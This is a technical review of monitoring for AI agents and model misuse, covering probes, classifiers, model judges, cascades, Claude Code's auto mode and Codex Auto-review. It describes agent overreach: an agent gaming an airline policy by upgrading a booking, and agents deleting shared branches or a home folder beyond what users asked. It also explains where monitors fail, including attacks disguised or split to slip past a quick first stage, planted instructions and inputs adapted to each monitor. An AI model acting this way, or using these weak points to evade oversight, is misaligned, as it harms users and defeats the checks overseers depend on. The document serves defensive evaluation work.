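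Monitors that used less computation did not always add less delay. A separate classifier can check a prompt while the main model starts processing it, so it need not delay the first word of the answer. The retrained layer needed an extra question at the end of the prompt, which could cause a delay. Probes and retrained layers have the advantage when monitoring the model's output, because they can score each token as the model writes it, while a separate classifier must process the token afterwards.

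The attacks in these tests were aimed at other systems, so the results could not show how well the monitors resist someone trying to fool them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues later tested a probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people attacking Anthropic's models. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, almost matching a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. These exchanges also predated the probe, so the attackers were not trying to fool it.

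A classifier's categories can limit what it catches more than its size does. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) points out that the two ready-made safety classifiers it tested, Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, have no category for an agent that obeys planted instructions. If the planted instruction is to forward an invoice to a stranger, the email may contain nothing that such a classifier would label unsafe.

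### Language models that give a verdict

A general language model can act as a monitor if its prompt contains a policy, part of the agent's record and a request for a verdict. The company can then change the policy by editing the prompt, without training a model. Even if the model returns only "allow" or "block", it has to read that part of the record first.

Pramod and colleagues give a formula for the cost of monitoring one task:

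cost = price per token read × tokens read + price per token written × tokens written

Both token counts are totals over all the checks in the task. If the monitor writes several answers for each check and averages their scores, the number of tokens written multiplies while the number read stays the same.

Suppose a task has 100 messages of 200 tokens each, and the monitor checks the 50 that come from the agent. At invented prices, reading costs $1 per million tokens and writing costs $5.

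| What the monitor reads and writes at each check | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current message, 10-token verdict | 10,000 | 500 | $0.01 |
| Current message, 500 tokens with reasoning | 10,000 | 25,000 | $0.14 |
| Whole history, 10-token verdict | 510,000 | 500 | $0.51 |
| Whole history, 500 tokens with reasoning | 510,000 | 25,000 | $0.64 |

Reading the whole history costs far more than reasoning, because the monitor rereads the early messages at every check. Doubling the length of the task would roughly quadruple the total reading. Prompt caching can avoid much of this expense by storing the computation for text the monitor has already read. Reasoning can add more delay than reading, however, because a model reads many tokens at once but writes them one at a time. At 100 tokens a second, the reasoning in the example would add about five seconds to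 every check.

Pramod and colleagues built about 6,200 simulated agent records to find out how much a monitor should read. In some, a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. In others, a tool returns planted instructions. The table gives results for Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B as the monitor, with thresholds that flag at most 10% of harmless runs. "In time" means the first alarm came after the agent first committed to something harmful but before the action that completed the goal.

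| What the monitor reads and judges | Split requests: caught | Split requests: in time | Planted instructions: caught | Planted instructions: in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message; judges the action | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Whole history, at every message; judges the intent of all the tasks | 95.6% | 16.6% | no usable threshold | no usable threshold |
| Whole history, at the agent's messages; judges the action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
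| Quotes that a first call picks from the history; a second call judges them | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

Access to history raised the share caught by 16 to 18 percentage points when the monitor judged the agent's action. A monitor that checked every message caught barely more of the split requests than one that checked only the agent's messages, and it raised the alarm too early more often. Those two monitors also received different questions, so the test does not isolate the effect of checking more often.

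The monitor that judged the intent of all the tasks failed on planted instructions because it reacted to them even when the agent ignored them. In the harmless runs, a tool also returned planted instructions, and the monitor flagged at least 63% of these runs at every threshold that produced any flags. A security team might want to know about such attacks, but they are no reason to stop an agent that has ignored the instructions.

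The timing rule is stricter than it needs to be. In one example, the agent drafts an email to steal employees' passwords at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and passes on the stolen data at message 68. An alarm at message 14 counts as too early, though many companies would want it. Allowing alarms up to four messages before the window raised the share counted as in time by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors examined. The 10% limit on false alarms, however, is generous. A company with 1,000 harmless runs a day could get up to 100 false alarms daily.

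Smaller monitors did well on only one kind of attack. Models with 2 billion parameters could still separate split requests from harmless work when they were given the whole history and asked about the agent's action. On planted instructions, the chance that the monitor scored a random harmful run above a random harmless one fell from 98% with 27 billion parameters to 81% with 2 billion.

### Language models that reason first

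Reasoning lets a monitor compare an action with the user's request, or connect steps that look innocent separately. The evidence that reasoning helps monitors catch more harm is surprisingly weak.

Pramod and colleagues tested a monitor that looked for harmful goals in the messages from users and tools. It normally wrote a few sentences before giving a score. A version that reasoned step by step wrote 10 to 100 times as many tokens. Its recall on split requests rose only from 94.4% to 94.9%, but the share caught in time rose from 13.6% to 26.1%. It caught 22% of planted instructions, none of them in time.

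Asking the original monitor to judge the agent's action made a much larger difference on runs with planted instructions. It then caught 73% of those runs, and 62% in time, while its recall on split requests barely changed. Both versions already wrote some reasoning, so the comparison measures only the effect of longer reasoning. Felicia and colleagues compared a monitor with and without written reasoning and found that the reasoning led to almost no gain in early alarms.

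Reasoning can also make a monitor less effective when a company must keep false alarms very low. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found that reasoning improved overall accuracy in safety checks and in detecting made-up claims, but could lower recall when the false positive rate had to stay very low. The reasoning model it tested wrongly flagged 15.3% of harmless cases in the safety checks. The model initially gave one safe input a 9% chance of being unsafe, then raised that to 99% as it reasoned.

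This overconfidence makes the threshold less useful. A company can normally reduce false alarms by acting only on high scores, though it then misses some real detections. If reasoning pushes the scores of mistaken flags to 99% too, the company can't filter them out without discarding many correct ones.

A larger model does not always catch more attacks. Kramár and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and the more expensive Pro the same instructions, and Pro often wrote more than the minimum 128 tokens of reasoning. Pro missed 16.0% of short attacks, while Flash missed 8.6%. Pro also flagged fewer harmless security questions (6.7%, compared with 14.1% for Flash), so it may have been more cautious about raising an alarm rather than worse at recognising attacks. Flash was the better model to combine with a probe at every level of spending, even when the calculation ignored the cost of Pro's reasoning.

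Long reasoning is therefore a poor default for every action. It may be more useful on difficult cases that a faster monitor has picked out, but none of these tests measured that directly.

### Rules against model judges

*SARC* rules out using a second language model as a judge, partly because another model call could double the wait. It also objects that a model judge can give different answers to the same question, when the check is meant to limit that unpredictability.

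The objection about delay is weak by *SARC*'s own figures, which put a call to a strong agent's model at tens of seconds. If that call takes 20 seconds and the tool takes one, a judge like the one Chen and colleagues built would add about 7% to the wait. A judge would double the wait only if it took about as long as the agent. Unpredictability is a stronger objection, especially when the judge and the agent are the same model and may share blind spots.

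Soteria's results support the case for rules. On airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, 64% of runs broke no rule when the agent was given only written instructions. A model judge that checked each call raised this to 76%, and Soteria raised it to 100%. With Claude Opus 4.6, the judge left the figure unchanged at 82%, while Soteria again reached 100%. Much of the improvement came from Soteria's rule monitor. With GPT-5.4-mini, adding the monitor to the planning system raised the share of runs without a violation from 80% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed without a violation from 50% to 60%.

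The comparison favours Soteria, however, because He and colleagues counted violations with the same formulas that Soteria enforces. A perfect score therefore shows that the monitor works as designed, but the agent may still have done something harmful. The judge was also the same model as the agent and ran with little reasoning. Another rule-based monitor, AgentSpec, reached only 84% and 86% with the two models after the researchers translated the rules into its format. Rules do not guarantee compliance if the software cannot fully express or apply them.

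Defenders of model judges can reply that fixed rules cannot detect intent. In one of the airline runs without safeguards, the agent upgraded a booking to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation, a trick the airline's policy did not permit. Soteria's formula accepts a cancellation if a booking record that the agent has looked up shows business class. An agent could therefore upgrade the booking, look it up again, confirm that no flight had departed and pass the check. The developers could add a rule against this trick, but only after someone had thought of it. *SARC* concedes that if a rule misses a class of harmful actions, the system can only be audited against the wrong specification.

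As a compromise, it proposes distilling the necessary judgement into a fixed classifier, which would be fast and give the same answer every time. Probes and small classifiers fit that description, but they can still be wrong. The Gemini window probe missed 42% of disguised attacks.

The evidence favours using rules for every requirement that developers can define by amount, recipient, permission or order of calls. A model judge is worth its delay when the answer depends on what the user wanted or what a text means. In the purchasing example, one rule can enforce the €50,000 limit, and another can add up a supplier's orders to catch an agent that splits one purchase into two. A monitor must be able to read the employee's request to decide whether the goods match it.

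## Cascades that send only suspicious cases to a slower monitor

In a cascade, a quick monitor checks every action and sends only suspicious cases to a slower one. This lets a company use a language model as the slower monitor without running it on every action. Paul Viola and Michael Jones made the method well known in 2001 with a face detector that quickly discarded the parts of an image that plainly contained no face.

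Suppose a coding agent proposes a command, and a probe or small classifier gives it a suspicion score. If the score is below a threshold, the command runs at once. Otherwise the software holds the command while a language model reads the user's request and the recent steps, then allows or blocks it. Claude Code's auto mode has two stages of this kind.

### Time, recall and false alarms

If the quick monitor takes t₁ seconds, the slow monitor takes t₂, and the quick monitor escalates a share e of the actions, the average check takes

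t₁ + e · t₂

The same formula gives the average cost if prices replace the times. The cascade is faster on average than running the slow monitor on everything as long as e is below 1 − t₁/t₂.

The cascade blocks an action only if both monitors flag it, so

recall = r₁ · r₂

false positive rate = f₁ · f₂

Here r₂ and f₂ describe how the slow monitor does on the cases it receives, which are harder than average.

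Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. The quick monitor takes 0.02 seconds per action and flags 90% of the harmful actions and 10% of the harmless ones. The slow monitor takes 2 seconds per action and flags 90% of the harmful actions it receives and 4% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All actions | 100 | 99,900 |
| Sent to the slow monitor | 90 | 9,990 |
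| Blocked | 81 | about 400 |

The cascade sends 10.1% of cases to the slow monitor, so the average check takes 0.22 seconds, about a ninth of the slow monitor's time. Recall is 81% and the false positive rate is 0.4%.

Developers can badly underestimate a cascade's false alarms if they measure the slow monitor on ordinary actions. In the example, the slow monitor might wrongly flag only 0.5% of all harmless actions, or about 500. Multiplying that 0.5% by the quick monitor's 10% false alarm rate predicts 50 false alarms, but the cascade produces 400 because both monitors tend to wrongly flag the same odd-looking commands.

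The quick monitor should flag far more actions than it would if it made the final decision, because escalating a harmless action delays it by only two seconds, while a harmful action that the quick monitor clears runs without being checked by the slow monitor. Even a perfect slow monitor could not raise recall above 90% in the example. The next table shows the effects that different thresholds for the quick monitor might have.

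| Harmless actions escalated | Harmful actions escalated | Overall escalation rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 1.1% | 0.04 seconds |
| 10% | 90% | 10.1% | 0.22 seconds |
| 30% | 98% | 30.1% | 0.62 seconds |
| Slow monitor checks everything | 100% | 100% | 2 seconds |

As the threshold loosens, each extra harmful action that reaches the slow monitor costs more. At the earlier price of $0.02 a second, moving from the first row to the second costs about $18 of waiting per extra harmful action. The next move costs about $100, and sending everything to the slow monitor costs about $1,400. That last price is worth paying for deletions that could each lose $50,000 of work, but not for file edits that would do $20 of damage.

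### The wait that the average hides

In the example, about 90% of the checks take 0.02 seconds and the rest take 2.02, so none takes the average of 0.22 seconds. The p99 is 2.02 seconds, slightly worse than if the slow monitor had checked everything.

When the quick monitor escalates more than 1% of actions, the slow monitor determines the cascade's p99 latency. If the slow monitor's times vary, the cascade's p99 is roughly the 1 − 0.01/e quantile of those times, where e is the fraction of actions escalated. That is the slow monitor's p90 when 10% of actions are escalated and its median when 2% are. A cascade that sends 10% of actions to a two-second monitor cannot return every answer within one second.

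A cascade helps much more with the total time of a long task. Over 200 actions, the checks in the example would take about 44 seconds instead of 400.

Some users will probably face long waits much more often than others. The probe that Kramár and colleagues chose for Gemini wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. A cascade built on it could make a security engineer wait for the slow monitor about ten times as often as other users, even if the average delay were short.

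### Anthropic's misuse classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes the best-documented cascade for language models, which blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues started with separate classifiers for the user's request and the model's answer. They replaced these with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request while the model is writing. The new classifier was harder to fool but needed 50% more computation, so they built two cascades to reduce that computation.

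In the first cascade, a small classifier read every exchange and passed the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The second cascade, which is the production system, replaced the small classifier with a probe on the protected model's activations.

| System | Computation (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
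| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cascade with a small classifier | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The cost formula explains the saving from the probe. The small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one and escalated about 10% of exchanges. If the large classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the first cascade costs

0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43

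The small classifier accounts for 77% of this total because it runs on every exchange, so halving the escalation rate would have saved only about 12%. The probe uses almost no compute and escalated 5.5% of exchanges, so the second cascade uses about 0.055 units. That is roughly an eighth of 0.43, which matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. When the quick monitor uses so little compute, almost all of the total comes from escalated exchanges, and halving the escalation rate would nearly halve it.

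The formula is less accurate for the previous step. The first cascade used 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier, but updating the large classifier alone would have reduced computation by a factor of three. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade, compared with the 2.3 that the formula predicts. The reason may be that escalated exchanges were longer than average and so took more computation to check.

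Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the production system adds about 1% to the computation needed to serve Claude Opus 4, down from 23.7% for the company's original classifiers. The paper also explains that the quick stage can tolerate false alarms because it sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, whereas the old system would have refused to answer.

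Anthropic reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% is for its original system, which is not in the table. Among the systems in the table, refusals rose from 0.036% to 0.050% when the probe replaced the small classifier, or from 360 to 500 per million exchanges. The eightfold saving probably justifies this increase. Anthropic measured the 0.05% by running the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it affect users.

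The evidence on security is weaker than it appears from the vulnerability column. A high-risk vulnerability was an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. Testers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the last-generation system, 5 in 569,000 against the first cascade and 1 in 198,000 against the production system. At the last-generation system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and testers would find one or none about 12% of the time. The first cascade's rate would produce only 1.7, so that comparison is even weaker. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and rewards between rounds. The results are decent evidence that the production system is no easier to attack, but only weak evidence that it is harder.

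The large classifier in the production system does not simply overrule the probe. The software combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score

Suppose positive scores mean harm and the system blocks anything above 0. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25 and the answer goes through. If the probe had given 4, the final score would be 0.85 and the system would block the answer despite the classifier's negative score.

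OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a cascade in which a fast classifier checks only whether a conversation is about cybersecurity. If it is, a reasoning model decides what kind of threat, if any, the answer poses and whether the user may see it. Recognising a topic is easier than recognising an attack, so this classifier may miss fewer attacks than one that looks for them directly. However, it must also escalate every harmless conversation about cybersecurity, and at a security company that could mean escalating nearly every conversation. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations to detect cyber abuse.

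Companies can also make the final decision less disruptive for people flagged by mistake. When Anthropic's safeguards flag a biology question asked of Claude Fable 5, a less capable model takes over. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update reduced these switches by about 85% in tests. Anthropic accepted that another new classifier would raise more false alarms during routine coding and debugging.

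### Letting the quick monitor decide alone

In the cascades described so far, the quick monitor could clear a case but not block one. Kramár and colleagues gave their probe two thresholds. It cleared prompts that scored below the lower threshold, blocked those that scored above the upper one, and sent the rest to a Gemini model to judge.

The best cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone. Sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse, presumably because the probe was more reliable than Flash on the cases where the probe was most confident. The margins of error overlapped widely, so the improvement in accuracy is uncertain. But the researchers estimate that a cascade that beat Flash cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone, a saving too large to be due to chance.

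If every prompt cost the same, an 8% escalation rate would suggest a figure higher than a fiftieth. But the test prompts ranged from short questions to about a million tokens, and the probe may have classified most of the very long ones without escalating them, leaving Flash with shorter prompts. The t₂ in the formula is the slow monitor's average time on escalated cases, which can differ greatly from its average across all cases.

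A cascade with two thresholds works only if the quick monitor's high and low scores are usually right. Felicia and colleagues tested one in which text patterns cleared or flagged most steps on their own, and a language model checked only the 25.8% with middling scores. The patterns were often wrong even at high and low scores, so the cascade caught fewer rogue runs than the language model alone and flagged about eight times as many harmless ones. It saved about 22 cents per thousand steps at the prices in the test, far too little to justify the loss in accuracy.

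If the patterns had been limited to escalating steps to the language model, the model could have dismissed many of their false alarms, but it still could not have caught the rogue steps that the patterns cleared.

### Video moderation at TikTok

Video platforms have a stronger reason to use cascades because they may receive hundreds of millions of uploads a day. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a cascade that TikTok uses in production.

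The quick stage, called the router, turns each new video into a list of numbers that represents its content. It compares this list with those of known high-risk videos, which TikTok selects partly by hand and partly with a clustering algorithm. Videos that are similar enough go to the slow stage. Moderators can respond to a new kind of violation by adding examples of it to the high-risk set, without retraining the router.

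The slow stage, called the ranker, is a model built on the 7-billion-parameter language model Mistral-7B, with an added component that processes images. It receives the video and a question about a possible violation. Its answer is one token, yes or no, so it spends no time writing reasons. The software converts the model's raw scores for the two answers, s(yes) and s(no), into a probability:

probability of a violation = e^s(yes) / (e^s(yes) + e^s(no))

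In this formula, e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not the escalation rate. TikTok can then move the threshold without retraining the model.

Wang and colleagues tested the ranker on 50,000 videos that the router had passed on, using the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. A conventional video classifier scored 36.8%. The large model did worse than the classifier before TikTok trained it for moderation, scoring 31.3%, but scored 61.3% afterwards. Training used 300,000 examples, a third of them moderation decisions, and took about 20 hours on eight graphics processors.

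TikTok then ran the cascade on live traffic for 12 kinds of violation. It automatically acted on 41% more videos on average, with increases of 22% to 66% for individual kinds of violation. Precision, the share of actions that were correct, rose by 19%. The cascade probably found many more real violations, since a rise in false alarms alone would have lowered precision.

The router discarded 97.5% of videos without adding delay, and the cascade used 1.5% as much compute as running the large model on every video. These figures are consistent only if the remaining 2.5% of videos took less compute than average to process. Otherwise, the cascade should have used about 2.5% as much.

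The offline test has a larger gap. Every test video had already passed the router, so the results measure r₂ but not r₁. Even if the ranker caught every violation it received, the cascade could still miss half of all violations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the router may miss some. It seems especially likely to miss new violations that look unlike anything in the collection.

Checking a random sample of discarded videos would show roughly how many violations are missed. If reviewers checked 3,000 and found no violations, TikTok could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 discarded videos broke the rules. That would still allow up to 97,500 missed violations per 100 million uploads.

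The same check is harder for agents because harmful actions are rare. In the earlier example, the quick monitor cleared about 90,000 actions, including 10 harmful ones. Sending a random 1% of them to the slow monitor would add only 0.02 seconds to the average check, but the company would need about a million actions to find one miss. Planting known harmful actions in test sessions would give an answer sooner, provided they resembled real ones.

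### Choosing which cases to check further

Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hua and colleagues (2025) on the best way to combine monitors under a limit on cost, though they chose a simpler design themselves. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, offers a useful starting point. It shows that the best way to rank cases is by their likelihood ratio:

chance of seeing these scores if the case is harmful ÷ chance of seeing them if it is harmless

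For any given number of false alarms, flagging the cases with the highest ratios catches the most harm.

Suppose a probe flags 80% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones, while a classifier flags 60% and 1%. If their errors are independent, 100,000 actions, 100 of them harmful, divide as follows.

| Flagged by | Harmful | Harmless | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 48 | 50 | 960 |
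| Classifier only | 12 | 949 | 12.6 |
| Probe only | 32 | 4,945 | 6.5 |
| Neither | 8 | 93,956 | 0.09 |

A person with time for 1,000 reviews would find about 59 harmful actions by starting at the top of the table, compared with about 15 by choosing at random from all the flagged actions.

This ranking requires running both monitors on every action. A cascade would run the classifier only on the probe's alarms, about 5% of actions, so it would not identify those in the "classifier only" row. The reviewer would examine the actions that both monitors flagged, then those that only the probe flagged, and would find about 54. The cascade therefore provides most of the ideal ranking's benefit with a twentieth of the classifier's computation.

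The lemma applies once the scores are known, so it does not determine when a second score is worth computing. The slow monitor is most useful when its answer could change the decision. That is usually more likely for a case the probe scores near the threshold than for one it scores far above or below it, which is why the Gemini cascade uses two thresholds. A very dangerous action may deserve a second check even if the probe classifies it as safe.

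### Monitors that make the same mistakes

Correlated errors between the probe and the classifier can invalidate this arithmetic. Suppose half of the classifier's false alarms fall on harmless actions that the probe has also flagged. The top row would then contain 500 harmless actions instead of 50, and its likelihood ratio would fall from 960 to 96. About one in eleven alarms in that row would be correct, instead of one in two.

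The effect of shared misses depends on how the system combines the monitors. Suppose one monitor misses 10 of 100 harmful actions and another misses 15. If both must flag an action to block it, overlap helps, because the system misses 15 when the misses overlap completely and 25 when they do not overlap at all. If either monitor can block an action, complete overlap leaves 10 misses, while independent errors would leave only one or two. A second monitor therefore improves recall only when it catches some of the harmful actions the first one misses and the system lets it block them.

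Averaging monitors' scores can let them compensate for each other's errors. Cunningham and colleagues compared the scores of their probe and two external classifiers on recorded attacks against Anthropic's models. The larger classifier's ranking of the exchanges was closer to the smaller classifier's than to the probe's. Averaging the probe with the larger classifier stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone, while averaging the two external classifiers helped only modestly. In production, though, the classifier can correct the probe only on exchanges that the probe has escalated.

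Low correlation alone is a poor reason to choose a monitor. In *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, Jha (2026) had 24 open models look for deliberate backdoors in programming solutions. Across 276 pairs, the correlation between two monitors' scores barely predicted whether averaging them would improve on the better one. Good monitors often agreed because they found the same real backdoors, while weak monitors disagreed because each made its own random mistakes.

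Jha separated these two sources of agreement with a simple model:

score = sensitivity · how detectable the backdoor is + the monitor's own error

Pairs of monitors that agreed because both detected the same backdoors tended to gain less from averaging, while pairs whose errors agreed tended to gain slightly more. These two effects cancelled out in the overall correlation. The second effect is surprising, and Jha does not offer a causal explanation because the monitors' skill also affects both measures.

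Jha then selected groups of monitors using one set of attacks and tested them on another. The best single monitor scored 0.733 on a measure of detection with few false alarms, where random guessing scores 0.05. The best group that Jha selected for skill and low correlation scored 0.723. Choosing models from different families brought no detectable improvement either. Consistent with this, *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) describes earlier findings that language models tend to make the same mistakes, and that stronger models do so more.

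These results are compatible with Anthropic's. Jha's monitors all read the same code as text, and many were much weaker than the best one, so a simple average could easily dilute the best monitor's score. Anthropic combined two monitors of similar skill that read different material, and measured the improvement directly. The tests also covered different tasks. A company should test the combined system on harmful cases it has not used for tuning, because a low correlation does not show that the combination works.

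*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points out that the usual measures of diversity assume every monitor sees the same inputs. An attacker can break that assumption by adapting the input to each monitor separately, which makes even a good test misleading.

When the quick monitor decides which cases the slower one sees, an attack that fools the quick monitor gets through. If the Gemini probe screened prompts for Flash at the same threshold, the cascade could stop at most 58% of the disguised attacks that Kramár and colleagues tested, even though Flash alone stopped 79%. A lower threshold for escalation would recover some of the difference but would also send more harmless prompts to Flash.

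## Automated approval of coding agents' actions

Coding agents used to stop and ask the user before most risky commands. Anthropic and OpenAI now let a language model decide instead, in Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review. To save time, Anthropic runs a quick check on most shell commands and uses reasoning on only a few, while OpenAI confines the agent to a sandbox and reviews only the agent's requests to act outside it.

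### An action's path through auto mode

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to finish a feature and then "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), a request Anthropic cites from its own incident log. The agent first reads and searches files with tools that cannot change anything, so these tools are on a fixed allowlist and run without a check. The agent then edits the source code. Edits inside the project folder also skip the check because the developer can review them later through version control, which records changes to the code.

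Users can add their own rules, such as one that always allows a particular test command. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one that allows every command starting with "python". Otherwise, the commands that could do the most damage would bypass the classifier.

Finally, the agent lists the branches on the shared server and proposes a command to delete every branch whose name matches a pattern. This command goes to the classifier, as do web requests and changes outside the project. The classifier is a language model that receives the developer's messages and the agent's tool calls. Its final instruction is to "err on the side of blocking" and to answer yes or no in a single token.

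If this filter allows a command, the command runs at once. Here the filter flags the deletion, so the same model receives the same text with a new final instruction to reason carefully. Auto mode then blocks the command because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the developer may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

The prompts for the two stages differ only at the end, so the second stage can reuse almost all of the computation stored from the filter. Most of the extra delay should therefore come from writing out the reasoning. A different model could not reuse that computation, so the time saving depends on using the same model for both stages, which probably makes them miss many of the same problems.

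The exemption for edits does not let an agent hide a dangerous command in a file. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier can read the script in the earlier tool call and is instructed to judge what the script would do.

Anthropic's article gives no times for the two stages, so the next table uses assumed times of 0.5 seconds for the filter and 4 seconds for the reasoning. The task has 200 harmless actions, of which 120 are file reads and project edits.

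| Design | Total time spent on checks |
|---|---|
| Reason about all 200 actions | 800 seconds |
| Reason about the 80 that are not exempt | 320 seconds |
| Filter those 80, then reason about the 8.5% that the filter flags | 67 seconds |

In this example, exempting harmless kinds of action saves more time than the filter does. But a rule that allows one command may also allow a dangerous option that the user did not foresee. Anthropic's *Auto mode config* describes a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the classifier, whatever the user's rules allow. Commands that would otherwise run instantly then have to wait for the classifier.

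### What the reasoning stage gains and loses

Anthropic measured the filter alone and then both stages together.

| Test | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data missed, among 1,000 synthetic cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage cleared about 95% of the harmless actions that the filter had flagged, but it also cleared some dangerous ones. On the real cases, the filter caught 93.4% and the two stages together caught 83%. The share of correctly flagged actions that the reasoning stage released was therefore

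(93.4 − 83) / 93.4 ≈ 11%

On the synthetic cases, it was about 4%.

The figures for real cases are imprecise. A 17% miss rate on 52 cases means nine misses, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 9% to 30%. The 11% depends on only five or six cases. The filter's 6.6% does not match any whole number of cases out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. Anthropic also drew the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

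In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

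Whether the reasoning stage is worth having depends on how much harm the missed actions do. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, the stage would prevent about 810 false blocks and let through about one more harmful action. At the earlier price of $5 per false block, it is worth having if the extra harmful action does less than about $3,900 of damage. It would not be worth having for deletions that could each destroy $50,000 of work.

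Anthropic has since reduced the role of user consent for the worst actions. Auto mode now has "soft" rules, which users can override by asking for the exact action, and "hard" rules, which apply whatever the user has said. For example, "force-push this branch" overrides the soft rule against force-pushing, but "clean up the repo" does not. The built-in hard rule forbids sending data out without authorisation. The classifier still has to detect the leak, but misreading what the user wanted can no longer lead it to allow one.

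### Codex Auto-review

By default, Codex's sandbox lets commands read files and write to the project folder and temporary folders, with the network switched off. A command that stays within these limits runs without review. If the agent needs more access, for example to download a package, it requests to run the command outside the sandbox, and a second Codex agent approves or denies the request.

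In the illustration by Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer examined 720 of 10,000 actions and denied 7. The agent continued in a safer way after four of the denials and stopped for the user after the other three. A user approving requests by hand would have been interrupted 720 times instead of 3. This 240-fold reduction is close to the roughly 200-fold reduction that OpenAI reports.

The reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to a low level of reasoning. The sandbox keeps the number of reviews small, so OpenAI can use some reasoning on every one without filtering them first. If each review took the four seconds assumed above, a 200-action task with the same share of reviews would spend about 58 seconds on them. This is close to the 67 seconds in the auto mode example, though real tasks will differ in how often they need the network.

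OpenAI measured how many harmful cases the reviewer denied.

| Test | Recall |
|---|---|
| Synthetic cases of an agent overstepping the user's request | 90.3% |
| Synthetic planted instructions, three kinds of attack | 99.3% |
| Synthetic planted instructions, all kinds of attack | 90.2% |
| Harder cases from MonitoringBench, a set of recorded agent runs | 96.1% |

The 99.3% covers attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. It drops to 90.2% when the test includes destructive deletions and tampering with data. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because it judged them minor, and that researchers often agreed with that judgment. In the MonitoringBench test, a run counted as caught if the reviewer would have denied any of its actions, which is easier than denying the harmful one.

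These figures do not show that Codex's reviewer is better than auto mode, because OpenAI's cases of overreach were synthetic. Auto mode caught 94.3% of synthetic cases but 83% of real ones.

Recall also covers only the actions that reach the reviewer. An agent could delete a file of unsaved work in the project folder without leaving the sandbox, and the command would never reach Auto-review. Auto mode normally sends such a shell command to its classifier. The sandbox's advantage is that the operating system enforces its limits, so persuasive wording can't change them. Claude Code also has an optional sandbox, which users can combine with auto mode.

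The programmer Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. The model had tried to point the variable that holds the home folder's location to a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This happened mostly when users had given Codex full access, without the sandbox or Auto-review. The reports do not measure how much Auto-review helps, because Sottiaux did not compare them with the number of users in each mode. But a sandbox that allows changes only in the project folder would normally stop this deletion even if no reviewer recognised the mistake.

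A sandbox poorly suited to the work can make reviews expensive. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that the reviewer's model calls add to a customer's usage. In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one customer reported that the reviewer took far more turns than the models the customer had chosen. OpenAI's documentation for the feature, *Auto-review*, advises users with too many routine reviews to allow specific safe folders and commands in advance. This also removes the delay, but the reviewer no longer checks the actions those rules allow.

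The April results may no longer apply to the reviewer customers use. *Purpose-Built Agent Models* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI replaced the fixed GPT-5.4 setting with the name "codex-auto-review", which would let OpenAI change the model behind the name. According to OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026), GPT-5.4 left Codex on 31 August for users who sign in with ChatGPT. *Codex CLI v0.153.0-alpha.5 & alpha.6* (Vaughan, 2026) describes test versions from September that prepare the reviewer before an action needs review. This should shorten the wait, but Vaughan worked from code changes and gives no timings.

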